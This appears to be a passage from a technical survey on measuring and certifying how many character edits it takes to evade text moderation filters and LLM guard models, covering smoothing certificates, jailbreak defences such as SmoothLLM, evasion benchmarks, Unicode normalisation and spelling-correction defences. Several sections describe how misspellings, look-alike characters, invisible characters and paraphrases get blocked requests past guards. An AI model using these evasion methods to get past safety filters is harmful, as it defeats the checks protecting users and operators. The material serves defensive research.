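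On four collections, this method and a more finely tuned version increased the average radius by more than 50%, while accuracy on unaltered text fell by at most two percentage points. The paper also reports that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That increase corresponds to roughly five more word edits, because any of about 50,000 vocabulary entries could go in any position, so each additional edit multiplies the number of texts by several million.

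### From words to characters

All these radii are measured in words separated by spaces, while the edit budget is measured in characters. A character edit inside a word replaces one word with another, which is one word edit. An edit that involves a space can require two word edits. Deleting the space in "raffle bingo" turns two words into one, which takes a substitution and a deletion, and inserting a space in "raffle" takes a substitution and an insertion. Replacing a letter with a space, or a space with a letter, also takes two.

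One character edit amounts to at most two word edits, so c character edits amount to at most 2c. A radius of r words therefore guarantees the decision against at least r/2 character edits, rounded down. The median radii of 2, 6 and 8 words become 1, 3 and 4 characters, and the ceiling at a 90% deletion rate becomes 3. If the attacker neither adds nor removes spaces, the guarantee covers r character edits. It also covers many more character edits when they fall within a few words, since rewriting every letter of six words is only six word edits.

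For one character edit, the converted figures compare well with LipsLev's. At least half of the AG-News items have a radius of 2 words or more, and the vote mislabels 6.67% of all items, so at least 43% have a correct label that no single character edit can change. LipsLev proves this for 38.80%. The vote is also far more accurate on clean text. For two character edits, LipsLev does better because it still proves robustness for 13.93% of items, while the vote would need a radius of 4 words, which is above the ceiling of 3 at the deletion rate used for AG-News.

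The method could delete characters instead of words, and the radius would then need no conversion. But a majority vote is guaranteed to withstand even one edit only if the program deletes the altered character from more than half of the copies. The program would have to delete over 50% of the characters for a radius of 1 and over 79% for a radius of 3. Few people could read such a text, and the *CERT-ED* experiments did not test whether a classifier can.

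Deleting individual symbols has worked on much longer inputs. In *RS-Del*, the smoothed malware detector correctly classified 91% of program files with a guarantee against any 128 byte edits. With a majority vote, this guarantee requires deleting more than 99.4% of each file. Certifying a file took on the order of a thousand runs of the model, while trying every possible altered file would take more than 10^308 runs.

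Some certificates can't be converted to character edits. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies language models within a radius that counts modified tokens, measured by Hamming distance. A typo that splits one token into two changes the sequence length, so the certificate doesn't cover it. A tester who reads this radius as a number of typos will overstate what it guarantees.

### Lower thresholds and cheaper votes

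A filter doesn't need to resist edits equally in both directions. People misspell blocked requests to get them through, but hardly anyone edits a harmless message to get it blocked. Huang and colleagues therefore allowed unequal thresholds in their malware detector. An operator could do the same with a text filter by blocking a message even when well under half of its copies are classified as harmful.

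If the classifier flags 95% of a request's copies and p_del = 0.9, the request's radius under majority voting is 5 words. If the filter instead blocks whenever more than 20% of the copies are flagged, the attacker has to bring the share down to 20%, and the radius rises to 13 words. But the filter then also blocks every harmless message with more than 20% of its copies flagged.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a low threshold of this kind to certify "unsafe" verdicts on pairs of images and text. It concentrates on pairs in which the image and the caption are harmless separately but harmful together. A method that randomly dropped parts of both could not certify any of these pairs, because the copies no longer showed the harmful combination. A filter that deletes words may have the same problem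 with requests whose harm depends on two distant phrases.

Each vote requires a run of the guard model, so checking thousands of copies of a message takes thousands of runs instead of one. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the full certificate with a faster test calibrated on a sample of ordinary inputs. On photographs, the full method certified 70% of the images, using 1,950 runs per image for the certificate. The faster test certified 56% using one run per image, although choosing the label still took another 50.

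This test needs less computation because its guarantee is weaker. It guarantees that, on average over many inputs, at most a chosen share, such as 5%, will pass even though an attacker has changed their label. It guarantees nothing about any particular input or class. The calculation also assumes that the inputs, before any tampering, resemble the calibration sample. That is reasonable for photographs from a fixed source but doubtful for a filter, because people who want to evade it choose which requests to send.

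### Certificates for language-model defences

Other researchers have tried to certify the language model's own refusals. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Some automated attacks do this by adding a string of characters, found by trial and error, to the end of the request. These strings tend to stop working when some of their characters change, and SmoothLLM, a defence that Alexander Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, relies on this. It makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes a share of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. If most copies lead to a refusal, the user gets a refusal.

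SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that the attack always fails once the defence has changed at least k characters of the added string. Here k is a number of random changes by the defender, not an edit budget for the attacker, and a larger k makes the attack harder to stop.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two language models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Vicuna, and found it too strict. The attacks' success rate fell steeply as the number of altered characters, k, grew, but didn't reach zero. For one attack on Llama 2, the fitted curve was 0.292 × exp(−0.376k) + 0.013, which levels off at 1.3%. The paper's revised assumption allows the attack a small chance of success, ε, after k or more changes. For ε = 5%, the curve gives k = 6.

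The paper's example is a prompt of 240 characters, 100 of which belong to the attack string. The defence alters 24 characters in each copy, and at least six of these fall within the string about 98% of the time. Each copy therefore has at least a 93% chance of defeating the attack. The paper recommends ten copies for a target success rate of 95%, but by its formula ten copies would succeed more than 99.99% of the time, and three would be enough to meet the target.

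That figure is probably too optimistic. The 5% comes from a curve fitted to results from many attack prompts, whereas the vote formula requires the chance for the particular prompt under attack. If a few prompts survive nearly every alteration, the defence would keep failing on them however many copies vote. The analysis also assumes that the attacker does not adapt to the defence. Even with better estimates, it would give a probability of stopping a known kind of attack, not a lower bound on the number of edits an attacker needs.

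Cheng, Yang and colleagues (February 2026) aim for a bound that holds against any attack. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, they make copies of the prompt, hide a random selection of the user's tokens in each, and take a vote across the copies. They report that with 70% of the tokens visible, the decision is safe against an average of 14.6 altered tokens under one attack.

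The paper's proof doesn't support that number. Let ρ be the probability that a copy hides all the altered tokens. The proof uses the same reasoning as the one for random deletion and reaches the same condition, that the gap between the two scores must exceed 2 − 2ρ. The theorem states the condition as 1 − 2ρ, which is much easier to meet. With 70% of the tokens visible, a single altered token is hidden in 30% of the copies, so the proof's condition requires a gap above 1.4, but the gap can't exceed 1.

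A simple case shows that the theorem is wrong as printed. Suppose a classifier is right on every copy except those that contain one particular word. The gap on the original text is 1, and the printed condition requires only 0.4, so it certifies the decision against one altered token. But an attacker who puts that word into the text changes the label of 70% of the copies, and with it the majority vote. The condition that the proof does establish cannot certify a decision against any altered tokens when half or more of the tokens stay visible. It allows at most one altered token when 30% stay visible and at most six when 10% do, the same limit as for deleting 90% of the words.

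Even the printed condition would not give 14.6, because it allows a radius of at most 7 with the 100,000 copies the paper describes and 70% of the tokens visible. The paper's attack tests don't depend on the theorem. The defence reduced the success rate of one automated attack from 84.2% to 1.2% in those tests, but that is evidence about particular attacks and not a proof.

### Checking a guard classifier from the inside

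A transformer classifier condenses its input into one long vector, and a final step turns a weighted sum of the vector's entries into a score. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, May 2026) presents a way to prove things about this final step, working with vectors instead of text. The researchers trained three guard classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and recorded the vectors for 10,000 toxic texts. Then they drew a box around those vectors and checked whether the classifier flags every point inside it.

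If the filter blocks the lowest-scoring corner of the box, it blocks every point in the box, so only that corner needs checking. Suppose the filter blocks scores above 0 and the vector has two entries, with weights of +2 and −1. The box runs from 1 to 3 for the first entry and from 0 to 4 for the second. The score is lowest where the first entry is smallest and the second is largest, which gives 2 × 1 − 4 = −2. The filter doesn't block that corner, although it does block (2, 1), a point near the middle that scores 3.

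All three classifiers had gaps, whether the researchers used one large box or several smaller ones. A gap alone doesn't prove that anyone can evade a classifier, because a corner of the box may not correspond to any text, and the method can't turn a vector back into words. But some of the toxic texts used to build the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, well below every threshold in the study. The large box contains those texts, so it was bound to fail. Running the classifiers on the 10,000 texts would have revealed the same errors without a proof.

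The researchers also fitted a smooth probability distribution to the toxic vectors and calculated how much of it lies above the threshold. At the threshold that best balanced missed harm against false alarms, the share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its share to 100%, but the classifier then flagged 59 of 100 harmless test texts instead of 6. Lowering GPT-2's threshold raised its share to 98%, but the classifier then flagged 83 of the 100 harmless texts. Llama made the fewest errors in ordinary testing, yet its share was lower than GPT-2's. Llama's vectors were too long for the most detailed kind of distribution, so a poorer fit may explain part of the difference.

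None of these results can be expressed as a number of edits. The boxes and distributions describe where toxic texts end up inside the model, but not how far changing one character can move a text. LipsLev's first two factors bound that movement for small convolutional classifiers. A similar bound for a transformer and its tokeniser would connect the two approaches, since the final step is already simple enough to check exactly.

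## Whether the edited text is still the same request

When a search gets a blocked request past a filter in two edits, the evasion is valid only if the recipient still understands the request. Many studies assume the recipient will when the edit budget is small. As Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) observe in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, these studies rely on the intuition that changing one or two characters leaves a sentence readable. That is usually true of random typos, but much less reliable for edits chosen by a search.

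### Small edits and large changes of meaning

One substitution turns "The pool is now open" into "The pool is not open", which reverses its meaning. Many substitutions can also leave the meaning unchanged. Unicode has a second set of Latin letters, called full-width letters, for use alongside Chinese and Japanese characters. Writing "Our raffle is on Friday" in them replaces all 19 letters, so the Levenshtein distance is 19, but a reader sees the same sentence in a wider typeface.

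Random edits seldom change what a text means. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in eight standard tests for language models with typos, extra spaces, added phrases and rewording. A judge model checked samples of every kind of change, and three experts also checked the kinds most likely to do harm. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the altered question kept all the crucial information.

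A search for edits that change the filter's decision will also find edits that change the request's meaning, because a good filter changes its decision when the meaning changes. Suppose a blocked request about parrots has 1,000 possible single edits. Ten of them produce a harmless question, such as one about carrots, and the filter rightly passes those. The other 990 leave the request intact, and the filter wrongly passes ten of them. Half of the 20 texts that get through are not valid evasions. If the operator improves the filter until it wrongly passes only two, ten of the 12 texts that get through are invalid. The better the filter is, the more a tester needs to check whether each text that gets through still makes the original request.

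Tran (2026), in *perturber*, presents an IBM tool that makes one controlled change to a text at a time, and measures how closely edit distance follows meaning. A language model judged whether 313 altered texts still meant the same as their originals. The rank correlation between edit distance and the share of "same meaning" verdicts was −0.37, on a scale where 0 means no relation and −1 means that the verdict became less favourable with every increase in distance. Similarity between the texts' vectors correlated more strongly with the verdicts, at 0.57. All 313 pairs came from only six source texts, so the exact values could easily change with different source texts. The judge also gave low marks to character-level changes that, according to Tran, a human reader would still understand. Part of the weak correlation may therefore come from the judge's difficulty with unusual characters.

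Levenshtein distance is thus a rough proxy for meaning. The best reason to keep it is that it is more stable than anything else in the measurement. Once a tester has fixed the unit and the normalisation, any two programs calculate the same distance for the same pair of texts, with little computation, and the result doesn't change over time. Human raters disagree with each other, and a judge model may rate the same text differently after an update. Tran points out that even "typos" differ from one study to the next, because each research group writes its own program to generate them. Robustness proofs also need an exactly defined set of texts, which a distance limit provides and "all texts that a reader would understand" does not. A tester can use the distance to count edits and measure meaning separately.

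### Asking people what they can read

Legibility, or whether people can make out the words, is the easier half of that measurement. Eger, Şahin and colleagues did early work on it in *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019). They replaced random characters with similar-looking ones and had six people with native or near-native English type out the sentences they believed they were reading. Even with 80% of the characters replaced, the readers recovered at least 93% of the text on average. For a 100-character sentence, this means the altered text was about 80 edits from the original, while the readers' version was on average at most about 7 edits away.

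Readers made a few copying mistakes even with unaltered sentences. When the program only added accents to letters, they did almost as well as with unaltered text. They found it harder when a replacement resembled a different letter, or when the program had altered digits, which are difficult to infer from context. The language-processing systems of the time lost up to 82% of their performance on the same kind of text. That figure is now mainly of historical interest, but the results for human readers should still hold.

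Seth and colleagues built LEGIT, a dataset of human judgments for training a model to predict legibility. They took 7,600 common English words of 4 to 14 letters and replaced a random share of the letters in each with look-alikes from a pool of about 12,000 characters. Paid raters saw two altered versions of the same word side by side, without the original, and chose whether the first was easier to read, the second was easier, both were equally legible, or neither was legible. After each round, the researchers made the next pairs more alike to collect more cases near the limit of what people can read.

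Three people rated each pair in the test set, choosing from four possible answers. All three agreed on 49.1% of the pairs, and only two agreed on 43.6%. The researchers removed the remaining 7.3%, where all three gave different answers. This is good agreement for a four-way choice, but the disagreements show that a single rater's judgment of a borderline word is unreliable.

The researchers then trained models to decide whether an altered word was legible and to pick the more legible of two versions. The best model worked from an image of the word. The table compares it with simpler methods.

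| Method | Legible or not (F1) | Picking the clearer version |
|---|---|---|
| Calling every word legible | 0.68 | 50% |
| Share of letters replaced, plus how far down the list of look-alikes the replacements came | 0.67 | 74% |
| Average visual similarity of each letter to its replacement | 0.87 | 78% |
| Model that reads the word as bytes | 0.89 | 77% |
| Model that reads an image of the word | 0.91 | 86% |

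The share of letters replaced helps predict which of two versions is clearer, but not whether either is legible. On words with more than 40% of their letters replaced, the best model's F1 score fell to 0.73. On pairs with similar shares of letters replaced, its accuracy in picking the clearer version fell to 76%. Some of these errors reflect disagreement among the raters. Where all three raters agreed, the model's F1 score was 0.96.

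LEGIT covers only substitutions in single words. A reader who sees the whole sentence can often guess a damaged word, so the ratings probably underestimate what people can read in practice. The researchers left out three-letter words because an altered "man" may come out as "ban", which raters would find legible without realizing it was the wrong word. The same can happen with longer words, such as "raffle" and "baffle". A tester therefore has to ask readers what the text says, not just whether they can read it, without showing them the original first.

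### Charging more for edits that hurt reading

Levenshtein distance counts every edit as 1. A weighted distance could give less weight to edits that readers hardly notice and more to those that make the text harder to read. A program can calculate it with the same kind of table as before, adding the weight of each deletion, insertion or substitution instead of 1. It has to compare all three options even when the characters match, because with unequal weights, keeping a matching character is not always part of the sequence of edits with the lowest total weight.

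The weight of each edit could depend on both the shape of the letters and their place in the word. People can still read words with their inner letters out of order if the first and last letters stay in place. *Word Form Matters* (2025) investigates this effect in language models. For example, an accent or a change of typeface could add 0.05 per letter to the distance, any other edit inside a word 0.5, and any other edit to its first or last letter 1.

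| Change | Levenshtein distance | Weighted distance |
|---|---|---|
| "raffle" in full-width letters | 6 | 0.3 |
| "raffle" to "ràfflè" | 2 | 0.1 |
| "raffle" to "rafle" | 1 | 0.5 |
| "raffle" to "riffle" | 1 | 0.5 |
| "raffle" to "baffle" | 1 | 1 |
| "now" to "not" | 1 | 1 |

The weights correctly place the full-width word close to the original. But "rafle" and "riffle" still get the same value, although one is a misspelling of "raffle" and the other is a different word, because the weights apply only to single characters. A program could add a penalty whenever an edit produces another dictionary word, but that would also penalize "raffles", which hardly changes the meaning. Accents are a problem too, since in many languages they distinguish one word from another.

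LEGIT offers some evidence that weighting is worthwhile. The method that averages the visual similarity of each letter to its replacement is in effect a weighted distance for substitutions. Its F1 score was far higher than that of the method based mainly on the share of letters replaced. No comparable ratings cover insertions and deletions, so anyone using a weighted distance today would have to choose the weights for those edits by judgement.

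A certified radius can be converted to a weighted distance, but the converted guarantee covers fewer texts. If every edit has a weight of at least 0.05, a text at a weighted distance below 0.15 is at most two edits from the original, so a certified radius of 2 covers it. "rafle" is only one edit away, but its weighted distance is 0.5, so the decision for it is guaranteed only if the tester also checks the ordinary distance.

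### What a language model can read

The recipient of the edited text depends on where the filter is placed. A filter on public comments protects human readers, whereas a filter on a language model's input screens requests that only the model has to interpret. People and models can interpret different kinds of damaged text.

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*. Their aim was to discourage students from pasting exam questions into chatbots. They added an invisible character after every visible one in a set of school mathematics problems. People see no difference, but the altered version of a 200-character problem is 200 insertions away from the original. DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 88.5%, while Qwen3-30B's fell from 95.6% to 57.5%. With three invisible characters after each visible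 one, DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved 70.6% of the problems and Qwen3-30B solved 2.2%. Whether an altered text is a valid evasion could therefore depend on which model receives it.

Larger models generally lost less accuracy than smaller ones of the same family. When Zhuo and colleagues split the problems into single-character tokens without adding anything, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B fell from 95.6% to 93.0% and that of the smallest Qwen3 model from 58.9% to 24.0%. A guard model such as Llama Guard is often smaller than the model it protects. If a request is too damaged for the guard to understand but not for the larger model, it can get past the guard and still be understood. These tests measured mathematics rather than moderation, so they show only that this is plausible.

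More edits don't always make a text harder for a model. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) inserted spaces inside words and asked models to find the lines that differed between two versions of a document. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku did worst with a moderate number of inserted spaces and partly recovered when nearly every letter stood alone. The researchers suspect that these models read ordinary text by words and fully separated text by letters, and that neither approach works well on a mixture. This task is unusually sensitive to inserted spaces because it requires exact matching. On mathematics problems, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku stayed close to their best scores at every level of spacing.

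Strong models lose little accuracy when text contains only as much damage as ordinary mistakes cause. In *Brittlebench*, the most harmful word-level change, such as typos or altered spacing, lowered accuracy by 6.49 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.32 for GPT-5, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. Both models now have successors, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. A model can also understand a question and still answer it wrongly, so these losses probably overstate how often models misunderstand misspelled requests.

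Language models don't seem to need special training to understand damaged text. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, found that small models trained only on clean text could answer correctly when words were missing or misspelled. Garg and Beck could also predict from a model's internal state whether it had recovered the damaged text. Models may do this differently from people. According to *Word Form Matters*, readers shift between the shape of a word and its context as the damage grows, while language models rely mainly on the word's form.

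If the text is meant for a model, a tester can directly check whether the edited version is still the same request by comparing the model's answers to both versions, as David and colleagues did in the typo experiment described earlier. A judge model is a poor substitute for human readers when the text is meant for a person, unless someone has compared its verdicts with human ones.

### EvoHarmBench and its human check

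*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, August 2026) requires a successful rewrite to remain readable. It starts from 5,002 posts, including advertising, gambling, abuse, pornography and spam, that escaped moderation on Chinese platforms until users reported them. A language model rewrites the posts over up to twelve rounds in response to a moderator's decisions. A comparison model then scores how recognisable the harmful intent still is, from 0 to 1. A rewrite succeeds only if the moderator passes it and it scores at least 0.5.

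The moderators were language models instructed to block violating posts. Against seven leading models, the success rate averaged 80.3%, ranging from 73.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 88.8% for GLM 5.1. Against six small models, it averaged 91.2%. The leading models missed 38.4% of the posts before any rewriting. This baseline is high, but the posts were collected because they had previously got past a filter.

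To test the readability score, the researchers had people judge a sample of the final rewrites. Two annotators labelled each rewrite, and a supervisor made the final decision. The table covers the 438 rewrites that passed moderation.

| Comparison model's score | Still harmful, according to people | No longer harmful | Share still harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or higher | 228 | 44 | 84% |
| Below 0.5 | 128 | 38 | 77% |

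People judged 83.8% of the rewrites that the score labelled harmful to be harmful, but the score found only 64.0% of the rewrites that people considered harmful. Its accuracy was 60.7%, whereas labelling every rewrite harmful would have been right 81.3% of the time, as Jian and colleagues acknowledge. The score hardly separates readable rewrites from failed ones, since most texts on both sides of the threshold were still harmful.

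The headline success rate isn't necessarily a lower bound on what people would find. Jian and colleagues regard their success rates as lower bounds because the score missed more harmful rewrites than it wrongly accepted in the human sample. But that sample was designed to contain equal numbers of high and low scores, while in the full results for leading models, 80.3% of all rewrites passed with a high score. If people would confirm 84% of those, the confirmed rewrites account for about 67 percentage points. Passing rewrites with low scores would add to this, but the evaluation counts them together with blocked ones in the remaining 19.7%. Depending on the mix, the rate by human judgement would be between about 67% and 82%. The sampling plan also provided for 260 rewrites with high scores, but the results include 272.

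Even the lower end of that range would be a serious result, but the result depends heavily on which model does the rewriting. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard rewriting model achieved 73.0%, while two alternatives achieved 39.9% and 12.3%. The standard model also scored readability, so the process favoured rewrites that the same model rated recognisable. It was given the original alongside the rewrite, which an ordinary reader would not have. The data are all from Chinese platforms, and the evaluation doesn't measure false positives.

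EvoHarmBench sets no edit budget and doesn't report how far the rewrites are from the originals, so its success rates can't be compared with robust accuracy at a given k. A filter could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### When the harmful text stays untouched

Checking validity is easier when an attack adds text without altering the original. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, June 2026) tested automated judges, the models that researchers use to decide whether a language model's answer is harmful, by putting harmless text around harmful answers and counting how often the verdict changed. For three general language models acting as judges, 57% to 100% of the correct "harmful" verdicts changed with at least one of these additions, compared with 3.4% for a classifier trained for the task.

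Two annotators then independently examined 80 of the answers whose verdicts had changed. They agreed that 75 still contained harmful content, and a review found that the other five did too. In two of those five, the added text had misled one of the annotators, much as it had misled the judges.

The result is clear but unsurprising, because the harmful passage was still there word for word. It can't be generalized to character edits or rewriting, which change the passage itself. Nearly one in five of the EvoHarmBench rewrites that people checked had lost the harmful meaning. Additions also use up an edit budget quickly. If the original text is intact within the new text, the Levenshtein distance is exactly the number of added characters, so adding a 60-character sentence uses 60 edits.

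### Paraphrase

Rewording a request can preserve its meaning but change the text by a much larger Levenshtein distance than character-level edits do. "Our raffle is on Friday" has 23 characters, and "We are holding our prize draw at the end of the working week" has 60. The distance between them is at least 37, because adding the extra length takes at least that many insertions. In Tran's test, rewrites by a language model had median distances of up to 0.52 relative to text length, compared with 0.13 for character-level changes.

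Commercial filters are sensitive to rewording. In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) tested moderation services from OpenAI, Google and Clarifai, along with Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to paraphrase comments from Reddit and from a public collection of online comments. The share of comments flagged changed by 5 to 32 percentage points, depending on the service and the set of comments. Translating one sentence of each comment into German and back changed the share by only 1 to 6 points. These are net changes, so the number of individual decisions that changed may be higher.

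Some of those changes were correct. The researchers read 300 paraphrases of harmful comments and found that 19 of 200 from the public collection and 16 of 100 from Reddit had become harmless. But after paraphrasing, OpenAI's service flagged only 35% of the Reddit comments it had flagged before. If roughly 16% had become harmless, most of the newly passed comments were probably still harmful. The test used an older version of OpenAI's model, so the figures don't describe the current service.

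Language models usually handle paraphrases well. In *Brittlebench*, the most harmful kind of rewording lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.38 percentage points, far less than typos or altered spacing did. GPT-5's score fell by 5.66 points, but none of the six open-weight models' scores fell by more than 1.2. Most of these models handled a text dozens of edits away from the original better than one with a few misspellings.

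The minimum evasion distance has no upper limit, so a successful paraphrase counts towards it. If the only valid evasion of a filter were the reworded raffle notice, D(x) would be at least 37. The filter would then look very robust in any test with a budget of five edits, even though a person could write the reworded notice in a few seconds.

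## Defences and the edits they add to the attacker's cost

An operator can make a filter harder to evade by cleaning each message before filtering it, or by training the filter on damaged text. The value of either defence depends on how much it raises the minimum evasion distance, D(x), and how much harmless text it causes the filter to block.

Cleaning makes some edits useless. If it turns a request and an edited version into the same text, the filter treats both alike, however many edits separate them. For example, ignoring capitals cancels all six edits between "raffle" and "RAFFLE". But if "rafle", which is one deletion away, passes the filter, D(x) is still 1, no matter how many other edits the cleaning cancels.

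### Equivalent characters

Normalisation is a cleaning step that converts equivalent characters to one form. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent characters should look identical, like the two ways of encoding é. Compatibility equivalents represent the same character but may look different, like an ordinary "a" and a full-width one. NFC merges only canonical equivalents, while NFKC merges both kinds.

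NFKC reverses all 19 substitutions in the full-width version of "Our raffle is on Friday". It doesn't change plain English letters, digits or common punctuation, so it leaves every ordinary misspelling in place.

The Unicode standard warns against applying NFKC blindly, because it can erase differences in meaning. For example, it turns 2⁵ into 25. The risk is smaller in a filter than in a word processor, since the filter can normalise its own copy and deliver the original.

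Normalisation can also turn one edit into several. Unicode has a single character for the joined letters "ffi", which NFKC expands into three. An attacker who inserts it makes one edit to the message but adds three letters to the text the filter receives. A proof that the filter withstands two edits to normalised text would therefore not cover this insertion.

### Letters that look alike

NFKC keeps the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" distinct because they are different letters that look the same. To detect such look-alikes, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2021) defines a "skeleton" for each string. A program computes the skeleton by separating accents from their letters, replacing each character with a standard representative of its look-alike group, and separating any remaining accents. Two strings are confusable if their skeletons match. The mapping covers about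 6,565 characters, according to *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* by the developer paultendo.

| Change to "raffle" | Edits as sent | Left after NFKC | Left after NFKC and skeletons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-width letters | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyrillic "а" for Latin "a" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The digit 1 for "l" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "ràffle" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "rafle" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Skeletons also merge unrelated words. The mapping turns "m" into "rn", so "modem" and "modern" both become "rnodern", and a filter that blocks one also blocks the other. paultendo's *confusable detection without nfkc* describes an implementation that drops this rule to reduce false positives.

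Skeleton mapping distorts text in other scripts more. The Russian word "сор" (litter) consists of three Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones, so its skeleton is the English word "cop". Many other Russian words would become mixtures of Latin and Cyrillic letters, which a learned classifier has probably rarely seen in training.

The standard is mainly about identifiers, such as user names and web addresses. The Unicode Consortium says skeletons are for comparison, not for display or storage, and acknowledges that the test may produce false matches. An operator could limit skeletons to comparing words that mix alphabets with a blocklist. A word with five Latin letters and one Cyrillic letter is suspicious, but a word written entirely in Cyrillic is probably ordinary Russian. With this restriction, the filter would still miss some substitutions, including the digit in the table.

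The order of the steps also matters, because the look-alike mapping and NFKC give different results for 31 characters. For example, NFKC turns the old long s, "ſ", into "s", while the look-alike mapping turns it into "f". The mapping can also change between editions, the latest of which is the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), so a test report should state which edition the filter uses.

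### Correcting the spelling

Spelling correction deals with the misspellings that normalisation leaves. Pruthi and colleagues put a word recogniser in front of the classifier. The recogniser is a small neural network that reads the whole sentence and predicts the intended words. For each word, it receives the first letter, the last letter and how many times each letter appears in between, so swapping two inner letters does not change its input.

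The recogniser has a vocabulary of 10,000 words and needs a fallback for the rest. The researchers tried leaving unknown words unchanged, passing them to a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary, and replacing them with the neutral word "a". They compared these fallbacks with an ordinary spell checker, using BERT on film reviews.

| Defence | Accuracy before edits | After one edit | After two edits |
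|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Ordinary spell checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, second recogniser as fallback | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, unknown words become "a" | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The most accurate recogniser used a second recogniser as fallback for unknown words and got 6.9% of words wrong. Replacing unknown words with the neutral word "a" raised the error rate to 10.6% but was more robust, because it gave the attacker fewer options. The researchers made every permitted edit to one word in each sentence and counted how many different inputs reached the classifier. Passing unknown words through produced a different input for 30.3% of the edits, compared with only 11.3% for the neutral word.

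That fallback suits film reviews better than moderation. If the recogniser fails on a misspelled "raffle" and replaces it with "a", it deletes the evidence the filter needs. The fallback also lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 84% in a test of whether two sentences mean the same, because it replaced some correctly spelled names.

A corrector can also choose the wrong word. "Rafle" is one edit from both "raffle" and "rifle". If the corrector picks "rifle", a filter for gambling advertisements may miss an advertisement for a raffle, and a filter for weapons sales may block a notice about a raffle at a village fair.

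### Lifting the limits on the attacker

These results apply to an attacker who follows rules. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list five limits that earlier tests of spelling defences had placed on attackers:

- Edit each word at most once.
- Leave its first character alone.
- Leave its last character alone.
- Leave words of fewer than four characters alone.
- Edit only lower-case English letters.

They ran their Charmer search against two defences, the word recogniser and robust encodings, lifting one limit at a time. Robust encodings is a method that Erik Jones and colleagues published in 2020. It groups words with their likely misspellings and gives the classifier one token for the whole group. The figures are attack success rates on film reviews.

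| Limits on the attacker | Word recogniser | Robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| All except one edit per word | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| All except the word-length limit | 74.61% | 0.96% |
| All except the last-character limit | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| All except the first-character limit | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| All except the lower-case-letter limit | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

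With all the limits in place, attacks on robust encodings succeed only 0.96% of the time, although the encodings lower accuracy on unaltered reviews from 92.43% to 83.94%. Lifting the last limit, which restricts which characters the attacker may edit rather than how many edits are allowed, raises the success rate to 98.09%. Without it, the attacker can also use spaces, digits and punctuation. Charmer took its characters from the reviews themselves, so most were probably ordinary ones that Unicode normalisation would leave unchanged.

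A claim that a filter withstands two edits therefore holds only for the kinds of edit the test allowed. D_A(x) denotes the minimum evasion distance when the attacker may use only edits from a set A. Since fewer edits are available, D_A(x) is at least as large as D(x) and may be much larger. A valid evasion that uses only edits in A still gives an upper bound on D(x), but proving that no such evasion exists does not give a lower bound.

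Without the limits, the word recogniser seems to have made BERT easier to attack. Charmer changed every correct decision, using 1.28 edits on average, compared with 1.47 for BERT alone. With an average of 1.28, at most 28% of those decisions can have needed two or more edits, so at most 25% of all reviews kept their correct label whichever single edit was made. For BERT alone, Charmer's one-edit search left 33% correctly labelled. Pruthi and colleagues had reported that the same kind of defence left 75% correctly labelled after one edit.

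A reasonable argument for the limits is that they help keep each word readable. Abad Rocamora and colleagues reply that only the sentence needs to keep its meaning, not each word. They checked sentence meaning with an automatic similarity score, so human readers might find that some of the successful attacks changed it. But an inserted space or full stop seldom makes a word unreadable, and a real attacker has no reason to avoid using one.

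### Placing similar spellings together

A defence can give a misspelling nearly the same representation as the original word instead of correcting it. Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, tried this on Facebook posts that beg for likes, comments or shares.

Their method scores each word against about 385 index words by dividing the length of the shorter word by the Levenshtein distance between them, with a special value for identical words. "Raffle" and "rafle" both score 1 against "ticket". Against the much closer "waffle", "raffle" scores 6 and "rafle" scores 2.5. A small network then combines these scores with information about the words that usually appear nearby to produce an embedding, the list of values that the classifier uses.

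For pairs of dictionary words, Levenshtein distance correlated at 0.77 with the distance between these embeddings, compared with 0.05 for FastText, a standard method that builds embeddings from short letter sequences.

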